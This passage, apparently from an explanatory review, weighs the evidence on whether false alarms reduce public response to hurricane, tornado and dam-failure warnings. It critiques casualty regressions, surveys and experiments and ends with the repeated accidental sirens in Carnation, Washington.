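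If false alarms did lower it, the damage could be greater than people's stated reasons suggest. Among those who said their decision about a future hurricane would depend on something, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. But Baker, who surveyed 815 residents of the two states by telephone in January 1997, found a strong link between hearing an order and leaving. In South Carolina, 56% of those who heard that they must leave for Bertha left, compared with 18% of those who heard no official notice. People near the sea were more likely to hear the order and had more reason to go, which explains part of the gap. But in the strip closest to the ocean, 67% of those who heard an order left, compared with about a third of those who heard nothing.

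## The evidence that false alarms reduce response

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported a large cry-wolf effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. The paper compares deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different FARs. Two years earlier, Barnes and colleagues had written that research on natural hazards had produced no evidence of such an effect.

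### Tornado deaths and injuries

Areas differ in much besides their false alarms, so Simmons and Sutter used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Simmons, in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, a set of slides from about 2010, lists the other factors. They include the tornado's strength, path length and time of day, the economy and population of the counties it crossed, and whether a warning was in force and how early it came. The model for deaths has roughly this form:

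ln(expected deaths) = a + b × local FAR + effects of the other factors

Because the left side is a logarithm, a given rise in the FAR multiplies expected deaths by the same factor for every tornado. Simmons and Sutter found that a rise of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect persisted when they calculated the FAR over different areas and periods.

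The slides give smaller but still statistically significant figures of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries. By comparison, Simmons reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of mobile homes increased deaths by 36%.

Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning lead times had about equally large effects on casualties. They took this to mean that the weather service could not save lives by warning in more doubtful cases, which would detect more tornadoes but cause more false alarms, or by warning in fewer.

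But casualties are only indirect evidence about behavior. Suppose hills in some areas hide tornadoes from both radar and residents. Forecasters there would make more mistakes and people would have less time to react, so both the FAR and the death toll would be high even if everyone trusted the warnings. A few terrible storms also strongly influence any such estimate. According to Simmons's slides, 228 of the 50,445 tornadoes between 1950 and 2007 caused about two-thirds of the deaths.

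The warnings have also changed. The weather service warned whole counties until October 2007, when it switched to smaller areas drawn around each storm (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019, *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*). The average warned area shrank to about 40% of its former size. All of Simmons and Sutter's data come from the earlier system, under which more people received warnings for storms that were not heading toward them, so their estimates may overstate the effect of false alarms today.

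### Trust and intended response

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied how forecasters' errors might affect the public's response. In a large regional survey, people who thought the tornado warning system was less accurate also trusted the weather service less. Those with less trust were less likely to choose protective action when given a hypothetical warning. Ripberger and colleagues also matched the answers to the weather service's archives and found that perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the errors people had experienced.

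Breznitz's account predicts this pattern, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the distrust or the perceived false alarms came first. People who already distrust the weather service may remember more of its mistakes, and Trainor and colleagues say that trust and perceived false alarms probably influence each other. The errors in the survey also included missed events, so a forecaster who avoids false alarms by warning less often may lose trust by missing more events.

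### What people did in 17 tornado events

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households after 17 events, most of them tornadoes that had just struck the county, and completed 804 interviews. They asked whether people had taken protective action and, if so, what, and compared the answers with each county's recent false alarm ratio.

People were less likely to act where the FAR was higher. The regression coefficient was −0.020 for taking any action and −0.049 for sheltering rather than doing nothing, for each percentage point of FAR. Such coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting. For a FAR ten points higher, the odds therefore change by these factors:

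Any action: e^(−0.020 × 10) = 0.82, or 18% lower odds

Sheltering rather than doing nothing: e^(−0.049 × 10) = 0.61, or 39% lower odds

If 60% of people act in one county, the model predicts that about 55% would act in an otherwise similar county with a FAR ten points higher. The effect on sheltering is more worrying. If the split between people who shelter and people who do nothing were even, a FAR ten points higher would change it to about 38% sheltering and 62% doing nothing.

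Trainor and colleagues called this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the FAR and protective action, but urged significant caution in interpreting it. One reason for caution is that the *perceived* FAR did not predict action. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of their counties had a recorded FAR above 50%. The recorded FAR did not predict the perceived FAR when the analysis controlled for other factors.

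This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice false alarms, lose faith and stop responding. Trust in local weather providers didn't clearly predict action either. People may learn from false alarms without counting them, so that someone who has sat in the basement for nothing several times becomes slower to go down there without deciding that the forecasters are unreliable. The timing of the interviews may also have hidden a real connection, because people who had just lived through a tornado may have found it hard to think of warnings as false. But the recorded FAR may instead reflect some other difference between the counties.

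The 804 interviews covered only 17 counties, and everyone in a county had the same FAR, so they give much less information about the effect of the FAR than 804 independent cases would. The paper describes no adjustment for this. The reported fit statistics also imply that the model for taking any action included only about 370 people and the model for sheltering about 320, presumably because the others had left a question unanswered.

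The events also differed widely. Two were false alarms, two were EF4 tornadoes (the second-highest category of strength), and one was a tornado that struck the Bronx without a warning. The models did not control for storm strength. They also used a FAR that included the year of the event, so a false alarm on the day raised the county's FAR. A false alarm probably also gave people fewer visible reasons to shelter. Together, these effects could produce some of the correlation even if earlier false alarms had no effect.

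The response rate was 11%, partly because the interviewers called each number no more than four times to finish quickly. They called only landlines, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. These flaws limit how far the results apply to the public, but they don't obviously explain why people in high-FAR counties would report less action.

About 41% of respondents defined a false alarm as a justified error, in which forecasters had good reason to warn but the tornado did not develop or went elsewhere. Another 35% described an unjustified error, ranging from a spotter's honest mistake to a deliberate lie. Others thought of siren tests or malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false tornado alarm. Mileti and Sorensen's argument suggests that people who see false alarms as justified should keep responding, but respondents' definitions did not predict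 whether they took protective action.

### Four surveys that found no such effect

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2016 they surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of the tornado warnings in their area were false. The recorded FAR in their counties averaged 87% to 88%, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. As in Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people's estimates were unrelated to the recorded FAR.

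The recorded FAR did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action after an alert, and this null result is not due to the study being too small. The table uses the coefficients and standard errors from both papers to show how the odds of acting change when the county FAR is ten points higher.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 18% lower | 29% lower to 6% lower |
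| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | 6% higher | 3% lower to 15% higher |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | 3% higher | 6% lower to 13% higher |

Lim and colleagues' intervals include a small harmful effect, but not one as large as Trainor and colleagues' best estimate. Trainor and colleagues' interval is too narrow, however, given the small number of counties. With a wider interval, the two studies might be compatible with the same small effect.

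People who *perceived* more false alarms were more likely to report protective action. A perceived FAR ten points higher was associated with about 8% higher odds of acting. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and leave it to future research. One plausible explanation is that acting on warnings makes people notice false alarms. A family that goes to the basement at every warning will remember the times nothing happened, while a family that ignores warnings may never find out which were false. Another possibility is that people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and shelter more often.

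The answers are also hard to interpret because people who thought alerts were more accurate were more likely to act too. Perceived FAR and perceived accuracy should be near opposites, yet they were almost uncorrelated. Some respondents may not have understood the questions as the researchers intended. A 2017 survey of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Lim and colleagues cite, found that students who perceived a higher FAR sheltered *less*.

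Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it, but their data give some reason for hesitation. When they asked people why they had not acted, 868 said a previous experience indicated they were not in danger, and 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. The first answer could well reflect false alarms, though it also covers other experiences. After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

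### Why the tornado studies disagree

The two teams measured action differently. Trainor and colleagues asked about a particular event within the past month. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, possibly much longer ago, and counted collecting supplies as well as going to a safe place. Poor memory would blur any real difference between counties, so the shorter recall period favors Trainor and colleagues.

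The county FAR is also a very rough measure of what people have experienced. Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties with an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years. At that rate, a three-year FAR would depend on seven or eight warnings, and one extra tornado would change it by about 13 points. Some counties reach 100% after a handful of warnings. Such random error usually makes a real effect look smaller, which might help explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect. It does not explain why Trainor and colleagues found one, but with 17 counties and such different storms, their result could be due to chance or to the storms themselves.

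On balance, the behavioral surveys seem to support a modest effect at most. Trainor and colleagues measure action better, while Lim and colleagues compare many more places. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures make the effect harder to dismiss entirely, because they are a different kind of data and point in the same direction as Trainor and colleagues' results.

### Experiments with false alarms

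Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places, because the researcher decides who gets false alarms. Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024), each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment on weather decisions by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn. They asked 354 psychology students to play a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students received advice on whether to salt, based on real forecasts. False alarms made up 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) in the normal condition and 38 of 56 (68%) in another.

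Students who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less. The advice was still well worth following, since salting on all 56 nights would have cost $56,000 and prevented 18 penalties totaling $90,000. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate and said that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first controlled experiment to find evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions.

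Lim and colleagues report, however, that reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. An agency may therefore not win back the public by making its warnings slightly more accurate. Some of the compliance lost when false alarms increased may also have had little to do with trust. Recommending action more often meant including nights with a lower chance of freezing, when students may have sensibly hesitated to follow the advice.

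Students complied more and made better decisions when they were told the probability of freezing than when false alarms were reduced. With these costs, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, so a student who sees "30%" can understand why the advice is to salt and why the road will probably not freeze. But the students made the same low-stakes decision many times, which is very different from deciding once whether to leave home.

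Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023) also found a cry-wolf effect, in an online experiment described in Nautilus. Participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points to protect themselves against extreme ones. Those who often received false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when a normal season was forecast, because they had stopped trusting reassuring forecasts. Spending less after unreliable warnings can be rational. It is more harmful to ignore warnings that are still worth following, as LeClerc and Joslyn's students did.

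A newer experiment with repeated tornado warnings provides little evidence about false alarms. Fields (2025), in the master's thesis *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, showed 347 people three simulated warnings. Their intention to take immediate action fell from 4.30 on a five-point scale at the first warning to 3.30 at the third. But Fields did not tell them that the earlier warnings had been false, and the maps, always shown in the same order, placed them farther along the warned area each time. They probably saw less need to act because they appeared to be farther from the tornado.

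Fields also reports that people who were more tired of warnings trusted forecasters more, but this may be a misreading. The survey item asked people whether they began to trust forecasters *less* when warnings repeatedly failed, so unless Fields reversed the scores, the correlation means that people who were more tired of warnings reported a greater loss of trust.

The thesis is more useful on probability forecasts. Half the participants saw a plain red warning area and half saw one shaded by the chance of a tornado. The shaded map made people think a tornado was more likely to hit them at the near end of the area (6.50 against 5.58 on a seven-point scale) and less likely at the far end (3.50 against 4.70). Averaged over the three positions, people who saw the shaded map were less inclined to act. Whether this is a problem depends on where they are. An agency may want people at the far end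 to wait for more information if fewer of them would then shelter for nothing.

### The dam sirens in Carnation

Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam owned by the city of Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could flood the town, and residents would have at most an hour to leave. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system set it off by accident. A loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, the siren sounded for more than 40 minutes, and cars filled the road out of town. According to Nautilus, this was the first of eight false alarms by March 2024.

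Later alarms seem to have had a different effect. The mayor, Jim Ribail, said he drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody was coming. Collienne Becker, who had tried to flee in 2020 and thought she was going to die, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She had lost trust in the alarm but had not become complacent about the dam. The siren still frightened her so much that she left town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test.

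These are a few residents' accounts, not a count of who evacuated. Reactions also varied, and the director of the local senior center said the false alarms had left her organization better prepared. Still, Carnation is a more convincing example of the cry-wolf effect than most, because the same people heard the same alarm repeatedly and officials expected them to leave home each time. Residents learned what caused the first alarm, but the explanation was that the system could go off by accident, which gave them good reason to doubt it the next time.
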